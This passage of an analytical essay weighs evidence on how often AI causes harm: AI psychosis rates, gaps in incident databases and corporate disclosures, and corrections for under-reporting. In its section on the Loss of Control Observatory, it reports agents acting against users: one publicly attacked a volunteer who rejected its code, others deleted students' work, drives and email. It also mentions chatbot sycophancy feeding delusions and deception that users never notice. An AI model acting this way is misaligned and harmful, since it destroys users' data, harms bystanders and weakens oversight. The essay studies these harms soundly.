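Even with a precise question, the share of clinicians who have seen a case depends on how many patients each has treated, so it would differ from the share of patients affected. A third of clinicians would have seen at least one case if each had treated 200 patients and about 1 in 500 patients were affected, or if each had treated 1,000 and about 1 in 2,500 were affected. The published survey does not include caseloads. Members of a society for digital psychiatry are also more likely than most clinicians to ask patients about chatbots.

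The Vanderbilt study began after clinicians at the university's medical centre in Tennessee noticed more patients with delusions about AI. They searched its health records for words such as "ChatGPT" and kept the patients with a main diagnosis that included psychosis. According to *Characterizing artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis in a large academic medical setting*, this left 73 people. Three raters judged that 28 had AI psychosis, 17 had used AI without obvious effect, and 28 had delusions about AI but no recorded use of a chatbot. A friend might easily mistake someone in the last group, which was as large as the first, for a case of AI psychosis.

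Psychiatric News' *AI Psychosis More Common in Patients in Their First Episode* (2026) reports that the centre treated 215,712 mental health patients over the period, so the 28 cases were 0.013% of them, or 1 in 7,700. The similarity to Alexander's 1 in 8,000 is a coincidence, because psychiatric patients should be at much higher risk than the people in his estimate, and the Vanderbilt figure covers more than three years while his is yearly. His rate would predict about 27 cases a year among that many people, but Vanderbilt found 24 in the nearly two years after May 2024.

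Some of the shortfall comes from definitions, since a man who is convinced that his chatbot is conscious may worry his friends without ever seeing a psychiatrist. Many of the patients also probably attended only briefly. But the records miss cases as well, because a search for "ChatGPT" finds only patients whose clinicians asked about it and wrote down the answer. Søren Dinesen Østergaard, who led a similar study in Denmark, calls its cases "the tip of the iceberg" in Aarhus University's *New research*. That study found apparent harm from chatbots in 38 of nearly 54,000 patients, or 1 in 1,400, but it counted harms other than psychosis, such as suicidal thoughts and eating disorders. Østergaard attributes part of the rise in recorded cases to greater awareness among staff.

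Clinic records also overrepresent long illnesses if researchers count only the patients who are ill on a given day, a bias called the clinician's illusion. The Vanderbilt team avoided this by including everyone treated over the study period, but their data still omit people who recovered without seeing a doctor.

The third figure in the table is the 0.07% of weekly users that OpenAI reported in October 2025, along with 0.01% of messages. The share of users with explicit signs of suicidal planning was about twice as high. The weekly share is nearly six times Alexander's yearly rate. The gap would be roughly the same over a full year if the same people showed signs every week. If entirely new people replaced them every month, the yearly share would be about 0.84%, nearly 70 times Alexander's rate.

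The two estimates can both be right. OpenAI's count included people whose illness had nothing to do with ChatGPT, as well as people who told a chatbot things they hid from their friends. Some of the users it flagged were probably well. OpenAI warns that a system sensitive enough to find most rare emergencies will also raise false alarms, and compares this to testing for a rare disease. If 200 of a million users showed real signs, a detector that caught 90% of them and wrongly flagged only one in 2,000 of the others would flag 180 people correctly and about 500 by mistake. Those 680 people would be 0.068% of users, almost exactly the published figure, but only about a quarter of them would be real cases. OpenAI did not publish its error rates, so the true proportion could be much higher or lower.

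An even broader definition produces much higher numbers. Buck and Maheux (2026), in *Psychosis Risk and Generative Artificial Intelligence Use Frequency, Motivations, and Delusion-Like Experiences*, surveyed Americans aged 18 to 25 in July 2025. Among those whose answers to a screening questionnaire suggested a raised risk of psychosis, between 13.3% and 30.7% agreed with statements about delusion-like experiences involving AI, depending on the statement. Agreeing with such a statement falls far short of psychosis, and the participants were volunteers from a website that pays people to take part in research.

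### How often it happens and whether chatbots cause it

These figures don't measure how many people chatbots have made ill. Masley (2025), *Stories of AI turning users delusional don't make sense*, argues that a product with a billion weekly users will have many delusional ones whatever it does. Masley estimates very roughly that one person in 444 is especially prone to religious delusions, which would mean about 2.25 million such people among weekly chatbot users. Compared with that number, 10,000 people who believe that a chatbot is God did not seem surprising to Masley.

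This is a good reason not to infer a cause from many stories, but it doesn't show that chatbots are harmless. Being prone to delusions is different from having one, and the relevant number is how many of the 2.25 million became ill but would have stayed well without a chatbot. Masley also took the 10,000 figure from a headline rather than a count.

In Harvard Gazette's *What to make of AI psychosis* (2026), the psychiatrist John Torous distinguishes four roles a chatbot can play. A *catalyst* triggers psychosis in someone with no history of it, an *amplifier* makes existing symptoms worse, and a *co-author* encourages risky actions through a story that develops over time. When the chatbot is an *object*, the delusion is about the chatbot itself. Torous considers catalyst cases possible but "very hard to prove". Using these categories, the Vanderbilt raters judged the chatbot to be an amplifier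 in 64% of their cases, an object in 21%, and rarely a catalyst. Similarly, most of the people Alexander describes had an earlier illness or a known risk factor.

This can be true even though 61% of the Vanderbilt patients were in their first psychotic episode. At least 7 of the 28 must have been both first-episode patients and amplifier cases, because the two groups add up to 35. A first episode often develops gradually, and Julia Sheffield, one of the researchers, suggests that people turn to chatbots at that stage to make sense of what is happening. The chatbot could then worsen the illness without having started it. The raters also judged each patient's category from clinical notes, using a scale that nobody had validated.

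The timing of cases also suggests that GPT-4o may have contributed. Vanderbilt recorded about one case every four months before OpenAI released the model in May 2024, and about one a month afterwards. GPT-4o became known for sycophancy, or agreeing with users and flattering them, which could plausibly strengthen a delusion. But the number of people using chatbots was also growing, and clinicians were learning to ask about them. Either change would have increased recorded cases even if GPT-4o was no more harmful than the model before it.

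In Buck and Maheux's survey, 22% of AI users with a raised risk of psychosis used chatbots several times a day, compared with 10% of the others. This difference doesn't show whether chatbots increase the risk or whether people who are lonely and frightened talk to them more. Psychiatrists at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), and Stanford hope to learn more from patients' chat logs, according to UCSF's *Psychiatrists hope chat logs can reveal the secrets of AI psychosis*. Logs could show whether a strange belief first appeared in the user's messages or in the chatbot's, but not whether the user would have become ill without the chatbot.

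To find out how many cases chatbots cause, researchers would have to compare rates of psychosis with and without chatbots. Among a million users, 250 might become psychotic in a year even without chatbots, and 100 of those might bring a chatbot into their delusions. Their friends would report 100 cases of AI psychosis, which matches Alexander's 1 in 10,000, even though chatbots had caused none of them. If chatbots caused another 25 people to become psychotic, friends would report 125 cases and could not tell which 25 chatbots had caused, but the total number of people with psychosis would rise from 250 to 275.

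By the rule of thumb for group sizes, reliably detecting a rise that small would take nearly 7 million people in each group. National health registers are large enough, but people who use chatbots differ from people who don't in age, income and much else. A count of new patients would also miss most of the harm that the Vanderbilt raters described, because an amplifier worsens illness in people who already have it. Finding that harm would require comparing the severity and length of their episodes.

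## What incident databases record and what they miss

Alexander's survey could produce a rate because it also counted readers who had no case to report. An *incident database*, which collects incident reports from many sources, lacks that count because nobody files a report when an AI system works properly. But it covers failures that happened to thousands of people, far more than one researcher could encounter in a career, so someone who distrusts personal stories may reasonably turn to it for better evidence.

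### Three public collections

Volunteers send reports, mostly news articles, to the AI Incident Database, and editors decide whether each one describes a new incident or belongs with one already listed. The database accepts any alleged harm or near harm to people, property or the environment in which an AI system played a part. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) puts its size at 1,460 incidents around the middle of 2026.

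That definition is broad. In September 2026 the home page of the AI Incident Database featured the case of a former California police officer who had reportedly used a network of licence-plate readers to track a woman he was seeing. The network seems to have worked as intended. A researcher who worries about surveillance would count the case, but one who worries about unreliable software probably wouldn't.

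AIAAIC (AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies) also takes submissions from the public and has people review them. Its definition is narrower in that it requires a sudden event that has become public as a disruption, loss, emergency or crisis (Li, Bickersteth and colleagues, 2025, *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI*).

The OECD offers its own incident monitor to governments as an evidence base for policy, and compiles it mostly with software. A news service groups articles that seem to cover the same event. Language models then sort the groups into incidents, hazards (events that could plausibly lead to an incident) and unrelated news. Mengesha and colleagues found 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards in the monitor.

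The software processes news four days at a time, so it may record an article about an earlier incident as a new one if the article appears outside that window. For example, it can record news of a lawsuit filed a year after an accident as a second accident. Late articles are common. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) compared the date when a harm began with the date under which a database listed it, wherever both could be found. The median gap was 117 days, and in a quarter of cases it was 485 days or more.

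Allmendinger and colleagues merged all three collections as they stood in early September 2026. They checked that each of the OECD's entries described a harm that had happened, and combined entries about the same event. That left 9,001 incidents since 2016. Of these, 2,872 came from the AI Incident Database and AIAAIC, and 6,129 came from the OECD's monitor alone. AIAAIC seems to add between 1,200 and 1,400 incidents that the AI Incident Database lacks, judging by the latter's size.

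The choice of database can greatly change a sample. In *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*, Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026) gathered 1,331 incidents involving children: 1,143 from the OECD's monitor, 141 from AIAAIC and 47 from the AI Incident Database. Someone who searched only the AI Incident Database might have concluded that AI seldom harms children. Li and colleagues left the OECD's monitor out of their study of generative AI because nobody reviews its entries by hand and its definition is broader. This gave them 499 incidents they could trust more, but they missed many others.

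### Eight, 77 or three

A database entry does not always represent an event. Mengesha and colleagues searched for US cases in which a chatbot encouraged suicide or self-harm, or failed to discourage it. The OECD's monitor returned 8 matches for 2024 and 77 for 2025, an apparent steep rise.

Many of the entries were duplicates. Others were composites, articles about a pattern rather than about something that happened to a particular person. After removing both, the researchers had one case from 2024 and three from 2025, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

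The AI Incident Database had fewer duplicates, but its entries varied widely in how many cases they covered. It returned 2 matches for 2024 and 12 for 2025. Six of the 12 were about individual people, three described safety tests of chatbots, and three were composites, including one based on OpenAI's estimate of how many users show signs of suicidal thinking. Mengesha and colleagues had a language model estimate how many instances of the harm each entry covered. The estimated total rose from 2 in 2024 to between 10,014 and 110,025 in 2025, almost entirely because of two composites.

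Someone who hadn't read the individual entries could use these records to report, in good faith, that the harm had tripled, risen nearly tenfold or risen more than five-thousandfold.

Mengesha and colleagues argue that even a database with duplicates probably gives a reasonable lower bound for most kinds of harm, because so much harm goes unreported. This is probably true of troubling conversations with chatbots, which rarely make the news. The assumption is less safe for deaths in which a chatbot is publicly blamed, because reporters cover each one repeatedly. A reader can't tell from the entries alone whether underreporting or duplication is the larger error.

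### Six steps from harm to record

Mengesha and colleagues describe an incident's route into a database as a six-step funnel. The table traces two of their examples through the funnel, with some details added for illustration. One is a fatal collision involving a driverless car. The other is a credit-scoring model, used in a country where English is not the main language, that gives people lower scores for living in certain postcodes.

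| Step | What has to happen | Driverless-car death | Biased credit scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | The harm occurs and someone could notice it | Everyone at the scene sees it | Each applicant sees one refusal |
| Attribution | Someone recognises that AI played a part | Nobody was driving | The letter gives no reason |
| Recording | Someone makes a record, and it survives | Police and the car both keep one | The lender never compares postcodes |
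| Disclosure | The record reaches someone who reports it | A regulator investigates | No applicant can afford to sue |
| Capture | The database picks up the report | Newspapers cover it in English | One local article, if any |
| Scope | The report fits the definition | A single event with a victim | A slow pattern with no clear date |

The losses multiply. If *p* is the share of events that get through each step, out of those that reached it, then:

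share that reaches the database = p⁶

If harms of one kind have a probability *p* of 0.9 of getting through each of the six steps to being recorded, a database will contain 0.9⁶, or 53%, of them. If *p* is 0.5 for a second kind, it will contain 0.5⁶, or 1.6%. Harms of the first kind are then 34 times as likely to be recorded, although they are less than twice as likely to get through any one step. The database would have about 530 entries for 1,000 harms of the first kind, and the same number for 34,000 of the second.

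Mengesha and colleagues place AI harms on a spectrum of visibility. The most visible are sudden, dramatic and novel, particularly when AI is obviously involved and the victims speak English and can make themselves heard. One example is a US chatbot that goes viral for saying something shocking. The least visible are slow, scattered harms to people with little money or influence. Bias that comes to light through a court case or an academic survey falls somewhere between.

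The steps between a harm and a database entry are not equally hard to pass, and a single hard step can keep most cases out. If a harm has a 90% chance of passing each of five steps, but a confidentiality agreement blocks disclosure 98% of the time at a sixth, only 1.2% of cases reach the database. New laws have so far done little to increase public disclosure. The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents to the authorities, and California's law on frontier AI covers only a handful of developers and the gravest events. Neither law requires the reports to be made public.

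Small changes at each step also compound. If the chance of a harm passing each of the six steps rose from 0.5 to 0.6, because journalists had become more interested in AI and victims quicker to recognise its role, the number of entries would roughly triple (0.6⁶ ÷ 0.5⁶ ≈ 3) with no change in the number of harms.

The definition excludes some of the harms that worry researchers most. Li and colleagues point out that the loss of human creativity or critical thinking, like damage to the climate, builds up over months or years, so it can't appear as a single event. The power of a few companies over everyone else also grows gradually. Of the 9,001 merged incidents, 43% involve malicious actors or misuse. Among the 1,901 that Allmendinger and colleagues could match to companies' financial filings, only 40 concern the centralisation of power. A researcher who ranked risks by these totals would put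 misuse far ahead. That ranking may be right, but scams are easier to record as incidents than a company's growing influence, which usually has no specific date or victim.

### The people who send reports in

A small group of readers submits most of the reports in the AI Incident Database. Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025), in *From Incidents to Insights*, studied the 962 incidents and 4,743 reports it held in March 2025. Most submitters had sent one report, while a handful had each sent hundreds, and the most prolific were current or former editors of the database. Mengesha and colleagues later counted 5,866 submissions and found that 123 named people had made 84% of them.

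The database partly reflects what a few people read and care about. Richards and colleagues noticed seven incidents in which police had relied on ShotSpotter, a system that locates gunfire from sound recordings, and warned that the cluster might exist because a small team of editors had submitted many of the reports. The editors may well have found a real problem, but seven entries don't show that ShotSpotter fails more often than a system no editor followed.

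Nearly all the reports were news articles in English. The number of articles per incident ranged from 1 to 58, but it is a poor measure of how much attention an incident received. One prolific submitter said they stopped looking for more articles when new ones added nothing interesting or when they ran out of time.

The founders modelled the database on those that record aircraft accidents. Aviation investigators examine the wreckage and publish their findings, but an AI entry usually relies on what a reporter could learn from outside. Some records leave out the outcome. In one incident in Li and colleagues' study, a chatbot persuaded its user to have their dog put down. The researchers couldn't tell from the report whether the dog could have been saved, so they assumed harm had occurred, as they did in all such unclear cases. In 112 of the 1,331 incidents involving children, Jiao and colleagues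 could not tell from the reports what kind of harm the individual child had suffered.

Incident reports with little detail can show who complained and who responded. They are much weaker evidence about why a failure happened or how serious it was, and researchers with different threat models tend to disagree about both.

### What companies tell their investors

Companies know more about their own failures than reporters do. Those registered with the US Securities and Exchange Commission must tell investors in their filings about any risk that a reasonable investor would consider important, and they can face legal action for misleading statements. Allmendinger and colleagues used these filings as a second record alongside the databases.

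Researchers collected 18,229 filings from 328 companies that had provided or deployed a system involved in an incident. Language models sorted the incidents and the companies' warnings into the same 24 types of risk, and people checked samples of the results. For 1,901 incidents, a company involved had filed reports before and after the event. In 950 of these (50.0 per cent), the company had not warned of that type of risk before the incident and did not do so in its next filing.

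Companies reported the incident themselves in only 33 cases, or 1.7%, so a database that relied on such reports would have very few entries. Richards and colleagues also found little sign that companies acknowledged incidents elsewhere, such as on their blogs. Of the 163 reports that editors of the AI Incident Database had tagged as responses to incidents, only five were official statements that a developer or deployer had volunteered.

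Filings covered the relevant risk for 67% of system failures, such as crashes, false answers and security flaws, but for only 2% of harms to society, such as disinformation and the concentration of power. Two incidents from November 2024 involved Google's parent company, Alphabet. Its chatbot Gemini told a student to die, and Alphabet warned of harmful content in its filings. Changes to its search engine cut traffic to independent Turkish news sites by 60% to 80%, and Alphabet did not mention that type of risk in any filing before or after.

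The 2% depends heavily on how finely the researchers divided the risks. With seven broad categories, the share of harms to society that filings had covered rose from 2% to 42%, because a warning about inaccurate chatbot answers then also counted as a warning about damage to public information. Even with the finer categories, the researchers gave companies credit for vague warnings. In a sample of matches, nearly half relied on a general sentence such as Microsoft's "AI algorithms may be flawed".

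Allmendinger and colleagues conclude that filings record the risks companies face more than the harms other people bear. That fits the pattern, although they observed what companies disclosed, not what the incidents cost. They also started from incidents that had already reached a database, so they couldn't count those that never did. Their comparison leaves out companies that don't file with the commission, including OpenAI, which had more recorded incidents than any company in the study except Alphabet.

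The researchers identified 972 occasions on which a company first warned of a particular type of AI risk. Only 6% of these warnings came within a year after a recorded incident of that type involving the same company. Most of them (94%) came in 2023 or later, after the release of ChatGPT. Unlike the physicians in Ontario, who changed what they prescribed after one of their own patients bled, companies seem to have changed what they told investors mainly when AI was being widely discussed.

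### Reports from users on X

The Loss of Control Observatory collects posts on X in which users describe AI systems acting against their wishes, so it doesn't rely on journalists to report incidents. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience in London runs it with money from the UK's AI Security Institute. Shaffer Shane and colleagues used its prototype to gather 698 incidents between October 2025 and March 2026.

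| Stage | What remained |
|---|---|
| Search for posts that mention AI, contain words suggesting deception or shock, and include an image or a link to a chat | 3,391,950 posts |
| A cheap language model discards posts that are clearly irrelevant | 183,420 posts |
| A stronger model, Claude Opus 4.6, scores the rest from 0 to 9, and the researchers keep those with 5 or more | 895 posts |
| Software merges posts about the same event, and people check the 14 most widely shared | 698 incidents |

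To score 5, a post must include a screenshot or transcript that clearly shows the AI doing something that looks misaligned or concealed, and an ordinary mistake must be a less likely explanation. A claim with no evidence scores 2. Of the 698 incidents, 516 scored 5, so a threshold of 6 would have left 182 incidents, and a threshold of 7 would have left 30.

The scoring model did well in a small test. Two experts rated 52 posts, and their agreement was 0.70 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The model's agreement with their joint rating was 0.77. But the researchers had picked it as the best of nine models on those same posts, which they had chosen to include examples of each behaviour they were looking for. In the full collection, only 895 posts passed, about one in 205. A test on 52 posts can't detect an error rate as low as one in 500, but if the model wrongly passed that share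 of the posts that should have failed, about 365 of the 895, or 41%, would be false alarms.

Most of the harm was minor or easy to undo. In the only incident to score 8, an agent published a blog post attacking a volunteer by name after the volunteer rejected code it had offered to a widely used software project. A few other incidents did more damage. One coding agent wiped a system that held two and a half years of students' work, and another deleted the contents of a user's drive, including years of photographs. Shaffer Shane and colleagues caution that the most damaging cases are the hardest to call scheming, since a misunderstood instruction would explain many of them just as well.

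The Observatory's collection also misses deception that users never notice, because they can post about an agent's deception only after noticing it. An absence of such posts should therefore do little to reassure a researcher who fears AI systems that deceive people successfully.

### Why the count rose

Shaffer Shane and colleagues found 65 incidents in the first month of their study and 319 in the last, a 4.9-fold increase. More people complaining about AI might have explained the rise, so they also counted all the posts that had passed the first screening, whether or not they contained good evidence. These rose 1.7-fold, from 31,159 to 53,449. Posts that mentioned AI alongside any negative reaction rose only 1.3-fold.

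The comparison corrects for a general rise in discussion of apparent misbehaviour. If incidents had grown only as fast as that discussion, there would have been about 111 in the last month instead of 319. The increase was also far too large to be day-to-day variation.

Greater use of agents could still explain the increase in incidents. The amount of discussion about AI doesn't measure how much people use agents, and several new agents and coding models came out during those five months, including OpenClaw, the agent that deleted Summer Yue's email. If people gave agents 10 million tasks in the first month and 49 million in the last, the rate would have been 6.5 incidents per million tasks in both months. Agents also leave logs that are easy to photograph, so a shift from chatbots to agents could raise the share of complaints that come with good evidence, even if the complaints were no more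 justified.

The comparison may also correct too much. If agents did misbehave more often, more people would post about it, so the misbehaviour would account for part of the 1.7-fold growth in discussion. Dividing by that growth would then hide some of the increase the researchers were looking for.

Monthly figures since then make a steady trend harder to see. Sina's *报告称2026年已记录1664起AI失控事件，7月环比增93.76%* (2026), a Chinese news report on the Observatory's August update, lists 158 incidents in June and 306 in July. The table includes these counts and the earlier figures.

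| Period | Incidents | Per day |
|---|---|---|
| 12 October to 12 November 2025 | 65 | 2.0 |
| 13 November to 8 February | 314 | 3.6 |
| 9 February to 12 March 2026 | 319 | 10.0 |
| June 2026 | 158 | 5.3 |
| July 2026 | 306 | 9.9 |

Most of the original rise came in its final month, when Yue's post made headlines. People who had read about a deleted inbox may have been more willing to share a failure of their own. The collection also includes an entry that closely matches Yue's account.

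The headline of The News International's *AI 'loss of control' cases nearly double in a month* (2026) was accurate, but if the Observatory counted the same way throughout, July only brought the daily figure back to its late-winter level. DoNews' *英国AI失控事件激增* (2026), an automatically written news item, reports a record of 11.3 cases a day for the 30 days to 7 August, about 13% above the figure for February and March.

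The dip needs explaining as much as the rise, since the use of agents is unlikely to have halved between March and June. Better models, a change in the Observatory's methods or a loss of interest among people who post could each have lowered the count, and the published totals don't show which did. According to InternetUA's *Кількість випадків неконтрольованої поведінки штучного інтелекту подвоїлась за місяць* (2026), the Observatory itself warns that its numbers depend on how widely people use AI tools and how willing they are to speak openly about problems. The article also mentions a growing share of incidents with more serious consequences. That could matter more than the total, though people are also keenest to post about dramatic failures.

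### A wider sample with the same gaps

X attracts technology professionals and AI enthusiasts, so Shaffer Shane and colleagues expect their collection to overrepresent coding agents. A nurse whose hospital's software adds a false entry to a patient's notes is less likely to post a screenshot, and may not be allowed to. Many professional programmers can't post either, because their employers' code is confidential. The collection therefore comes mostly from software developers who are free to post, and a researcher who relied on it to learn about AI failures would read far more about deleted files than about misdiagnosed patients.

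The Observatory still adds a lot to the older databases. The AI Incident Database had only a small fraction of the Observatory's incidents, since few newspapers report failures that only lose a programmer an afternoon. But the collections overlap, because the OECD's monitor lists news stories about the Observatory's monthly counts as separate incidents. As a result, 306 failures that mostly never reached the monitor can appear there as one or two composite incidents. Adding the totals would count some failures twice without changing how most of the others are counted.

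Pooling reports widens a sample without making it representative. Suppose two harms are equally common, but 53% of one and only 1.6% of the other get through the six steps. The first will make up 97% of the entries whether there have been 1,000 harms of each kind or 10 million. More entries would only make the wrong proportion look more certain. A new source improves the balance if it records harms that the others mostly miss, as complaints to a bank regulator might for the credit scores.

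The four collections together would contain almost nothing of what the tester and the builder saw in a year of watching AI systems fail. The Observatory excludes experiments, so the tester's 60 cases of hidden rule-breaking might reach a database as a single entry, if the laboratory published them and a reporter covered them. The builder's 1,200 wrong answers about refunds would probably not be recorded, because a customer who loses $40 complains to the shop.

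## Correcting incident counts for amount of use and under-reporting

The shop could still count those refund errors in its own logs. Someone who works from a public list has to correct it first, because the number of incidents on any list depends on three quantities:

recorded incidents = amount of use × failure rate × share reported

If people give an agent 10 million tasks, it fails at one in 1,000, and users report 2% of the failures to an incident list, the list will hold 200 incidents. It would also hold 200 if people gave the agent a tenth as many tasks and it failed ten times as often, or if it failed a tenth as often and users reported 20% of its failures. To calculate the failure rate, a researcher has to find the number of tasks and the share of failures reported from other sources.

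If the number of reported incidents triples in a year while use doubles, the failure rate may have risen by 50%, people may have become 50% more likely to report failures, or both may have changed.

### A question with four parts

Mengesha and colleagues propose estimating harm and use separately and comparing how fast each has grown. Their six-step filter describes how harms go unrecorded in databases. The analyst first writes a question with four parts: the subject (who or what is at risk), the opportunity (what exposes them to the harm), the risk event (the harm to count) and the timeframe. For driverless cars, the question is how many crashes with injury or property damage they have per million miles on US public roads in a calendar year. Two researchers who disagree about whether chatbots are dangerous for teenagers may find, when they write this question, that one is counting deaths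 and the other is counting bad replies.

The analyst then looks for the best evidence on harm and on use. Official crash filings belong to the top tier because they measure the harm directly. In the second tier, the analyst combines partial sources, such as a survey and a census. In the third, the analyst asks experts for a plausible range, and abstains if the top of that range is more than 100 times the bottom or the experts can't agree. The result deserves only as much confidence as the weaker of the two estimates, harm or use.

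The two trends together place a harm in one of four classes.

| | Use rising | Use falling |
|---|---|---|
| Harm per use rising | Escalating | Concentrating |
| Harm per use falling | Mitigating | Receding |

A harm is unclassifiable if either trend is too flat or too uncertain. The labels describe only direction, so a "mitigating" harm can still be large and growing in total.

Comparing two periods is easier than estimating a single rate, because a constant bias cancels out. A database that records 1% of cases in both years will still show the right growth rate. The bias no longer cancels if the share of cases recorded changes, as it probably does with AI.

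### Chatbots and self-harm

In their main example, Mengesha and colleagues ask how often chatbots encourage suicide or self-harm, or fail to discourage it, when people in the US seek support over such thoughts.

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant conversations | 4 million | 12 million |
| Conversations in which the chatbot failed | 2.4 million | 4 million |
| Failure rate | 60% | 33% |

Failures rose by two-thirds, but relevant conversations tripled, so the estimated failure rate nearly halved. In each year, the OECD's monitor had fewer than one individual case for every million of these failures.

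No company has published such totals. The estimate starts from OpenAI's October 2025 figure that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Mengesha and colleagues apply that percentage to every week of both years and to every company's chatbots. They estimate that the number of weekly chatbot users in the US grew from about 34 million in January 2024 to 243 million in December 2025.

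The 0.15% has little effect on the failure rate, because it appears in both the numerator and the denominator. If the true figure was 0.3% in both years, there would have been 4.8 million failures in 8 million relevant conversations in 2024 and 8 million failures in 24 million in 2025, and the rates would still be 60% and 33%. The figure matters more to the trend in total harm. If it was 0.3% in 2024 and 0.15% in 2025, perhaps because early users confided in chatbots more, failures would have fallen from 4.8 million to 4 million.

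Mengesha and colleagues base their failure rates on OpenAI's test results. They assume that chatbots failed in 60% of relevant conversations until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October. But OpenAI made these tests deliberately hard, so the failure rate in ordinary conversations could be a small fraction of 60%, and the totals in the table could be far too high.

It is more believable that the rate of inadequate replies fell than that it had the exact values assumed here. OpenAI estimates that safeguards and model updates after August 2025 cut inadequate replies about self-harm in ordinary use by 65%, which is close to the assumed fall from 20% to 8%. The earlier drop from 60% to 20% has less support. Clinicians who rated replies to hard conversations about suicide found 52% fewer undesired answers from the October model than from GPT-4o, whereas the two assumed drops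 together, from 60% to 8%, would be a fall of 87%.

Other companies may also have improved less than OpenAI, whose share of chatbot use fell from about 80% to 60% over the two years. If failures fell by only 52% from August 2025, or if other companies' chatbots, which had about a third of the use by then, did not improve at all, the 2025 failure rate would be a little above 40%. If both were true, the rate would still have fallen, but to about 48%.

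Yearly totals don't show how much failures varied within 2025. Under the original assumptions, failures peaked at roughly 640,000 in July and fell to about 130,000 in December, no more than in January 2024, when far fewer people used chatbots. Researchers could cite this estimate to argue either that the harm grew in 2025 or that it collapsed.

To allow for error, Mengesha and colleagues assumed that each harm estimate could be wrong by a factor of two and each estimate of use by a factor of 1.5, and drew random values accordingly. They report a 58.6% probability that the trend is mitigating, 31.6% that it is unclassifiable and 9.8% that it is escalating. Most of the 31.6% comes from a penalty they apply when a trend's direction is uncertain. Without the penalty, the same inputs give about an 82% chance that the failure rate fell and a 14% chance that it rose.

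These probabilities depend on the two factors, which are rough guesses. The calculation also treats errors in the harm and use estimates as unrelated, although both estimates rely on the same user numbers. An error in those numbers would largely cancel when harm is divided by use, so in this respect the method overstates the uncertainty in the failure rate.

### Rates with a poor denominator

*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) tries to measure incidents per unit of use for advanced AI as a whole. It uses news reports, lawsuits and the moderation records of OpenAI and Anthropic to build an index of incidents, and numbers of users, messages, processed text and business spending to build an index of use. Both indexes are set to 1 in 2023. By 2025 the incident index had reached 3.8 and the use index 19.3, so incidents per unit of use had fallen by about 80%.

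The 80% fall was in the failure rate multiplied by the share of failures reported. If failures were a fifth as likely to be reported in 2025 as in 2023, the systems could have been just as unreliable as before. Trout and colleagues suspect that under-reporting is growing as AI becomes routine and single failures attract less coverage. This suspicion weakens their conclusion that the technology is becoming more reliable.

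The size of the decline also depends heavily on the measure. Public incidents per dollar of business spending on AI models fell by 91% over the two years. OpenAI's moderation actions per ChatGPT message, the only comparison within one company, fell by 12.5% between 2024 and 2025. A company that searches harder for violations will take more action even if users behave no worse. The lead author works for a company that insures AI, which gives it an interest in showing that the risk is manageable, though the report also warns that the worst incidents are becoming more severe.

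Counts of misuse are even harder to correct, because attackers don't report their failed attempts. Mengesha and colleagues found that complaints to the FBI about investment fraud rose from about 48,000 in 2024 to 73,000 in 2025. Older surveys suggest that only 4.8% of fraud victims complain to a government body or consumer group, which would imply about 1.5 million victims in 2025. But only 4,400 of that year's complaints mentioned AI, and nobody knows how many people received a scam that used a deepfake, so the researchers left the trend in deepfake scams unclassified.

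### Estimating incidents that no list contains

The share reported is usually the hardest of the three quantities to estimate, but the overlap between two lists of incidents can help. Ecologists developed this method, called *capture-recapture*, to count animals. They catch some, mark them and release them, then check how many animals in a second catch have marks.

Suppose that list A has 200 incidents, list B has 150, and 60 are on both. List A contains 60 of B's 150 incidents, or 40%. If B's incidents are typical, A also contains 40% of all incidents, so there were 200 ÷ 0.4 = 500. In general:

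total incidents = number on A × number on B ÷ number on both

The two lists contain 290 different incidents, which leaves 210 that are on neither list. The 95% interval for the total is roughly 420 to 580.

That interval is valid only if the method's assumptions hold. *Acute hepatitis C infection among adults with HIV in the Netherlands* lists four: the population is closed, researchers can reliably match cases across the lists, the lists are independent of each other, and every case is equally likely to appear on a given list. Matching entries across AI incident databases is difficult because one entry may cover a single event and another a pattern of events. If researchers missed 20 of the 60 matches, they would estimate 750 incidents instead of 500.

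Shared sources cause the opposite error. Mengesha and colleagues think the AI Incident Database and the OECD's monitor probably draw on much of the same news coverage. Suppose 1,000 incidents happen and newspapers report 300 of them. If one database picks up 200 of the 300 and another independently picks up 150, they will share about 100, and the formula will give 200 × 150 ÷ 100 = 300, which is the number of incidents in the news. The 700 unreported incidents don't affect the estimate, and they probably differ from the rest, because news-based databases over-represent large, English-speaking companies, as Allmendinger and colleagues point out.

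Medical researchers face the same problem when the doctor who records a disease in hospital files also notifies the national register. *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases* recommends using at least three lists, because researchers need a third to check whether two depend on each other. Only one study in that review had used that many.

Correcting for missed cases can also change a comparison between groups. Recorded cases of ALS, a fatal nerve disease, gave yearly rates of 0.57 per 100,000 among US military personnel deployed to the 1991 Gulf War and 0.38 among those who were not. *Estimating Prevalence of Post-war Health Disorders Using Capture-recapture Data (2022)* raised these rates to 0.76 and 0.44, which increased the estimated extra risk among deployed personnel from 50% to 73%. But the correction depends heavily on the statistical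 model. Six models gave estimates of 40 to 53 cases among deployed personnel, and the rate of 0.76 appears to come from the highest estimate.

### Bounds when the lists depend on each other

Researchers who don't know how strongly two lists depend on each other can still give a range. Sun, Van Baelen and colleagues (2020), in *Partial identification and dependence-robust confidence intervals for capture-recapture surveys*, did this for the number of people who inject drugs in Brussels. They describe dependence with an odds ratio, which is the odds of being on list B for cases on list A, divided by the same odds for cases not on A. With two lists:

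unrecorded incidents = (number only on A × number only on B ÷ number on both) × odds ratio

For the lists of 200 and 150 that share 60, the result varies widely.

| Odds ratio | Unrecorded incidents | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 105 | 395 |
| 1 (independent lists) | 210 | 500 |
| 3 | 630 | 920 |
| 10 | 2,100 | 2,390 |

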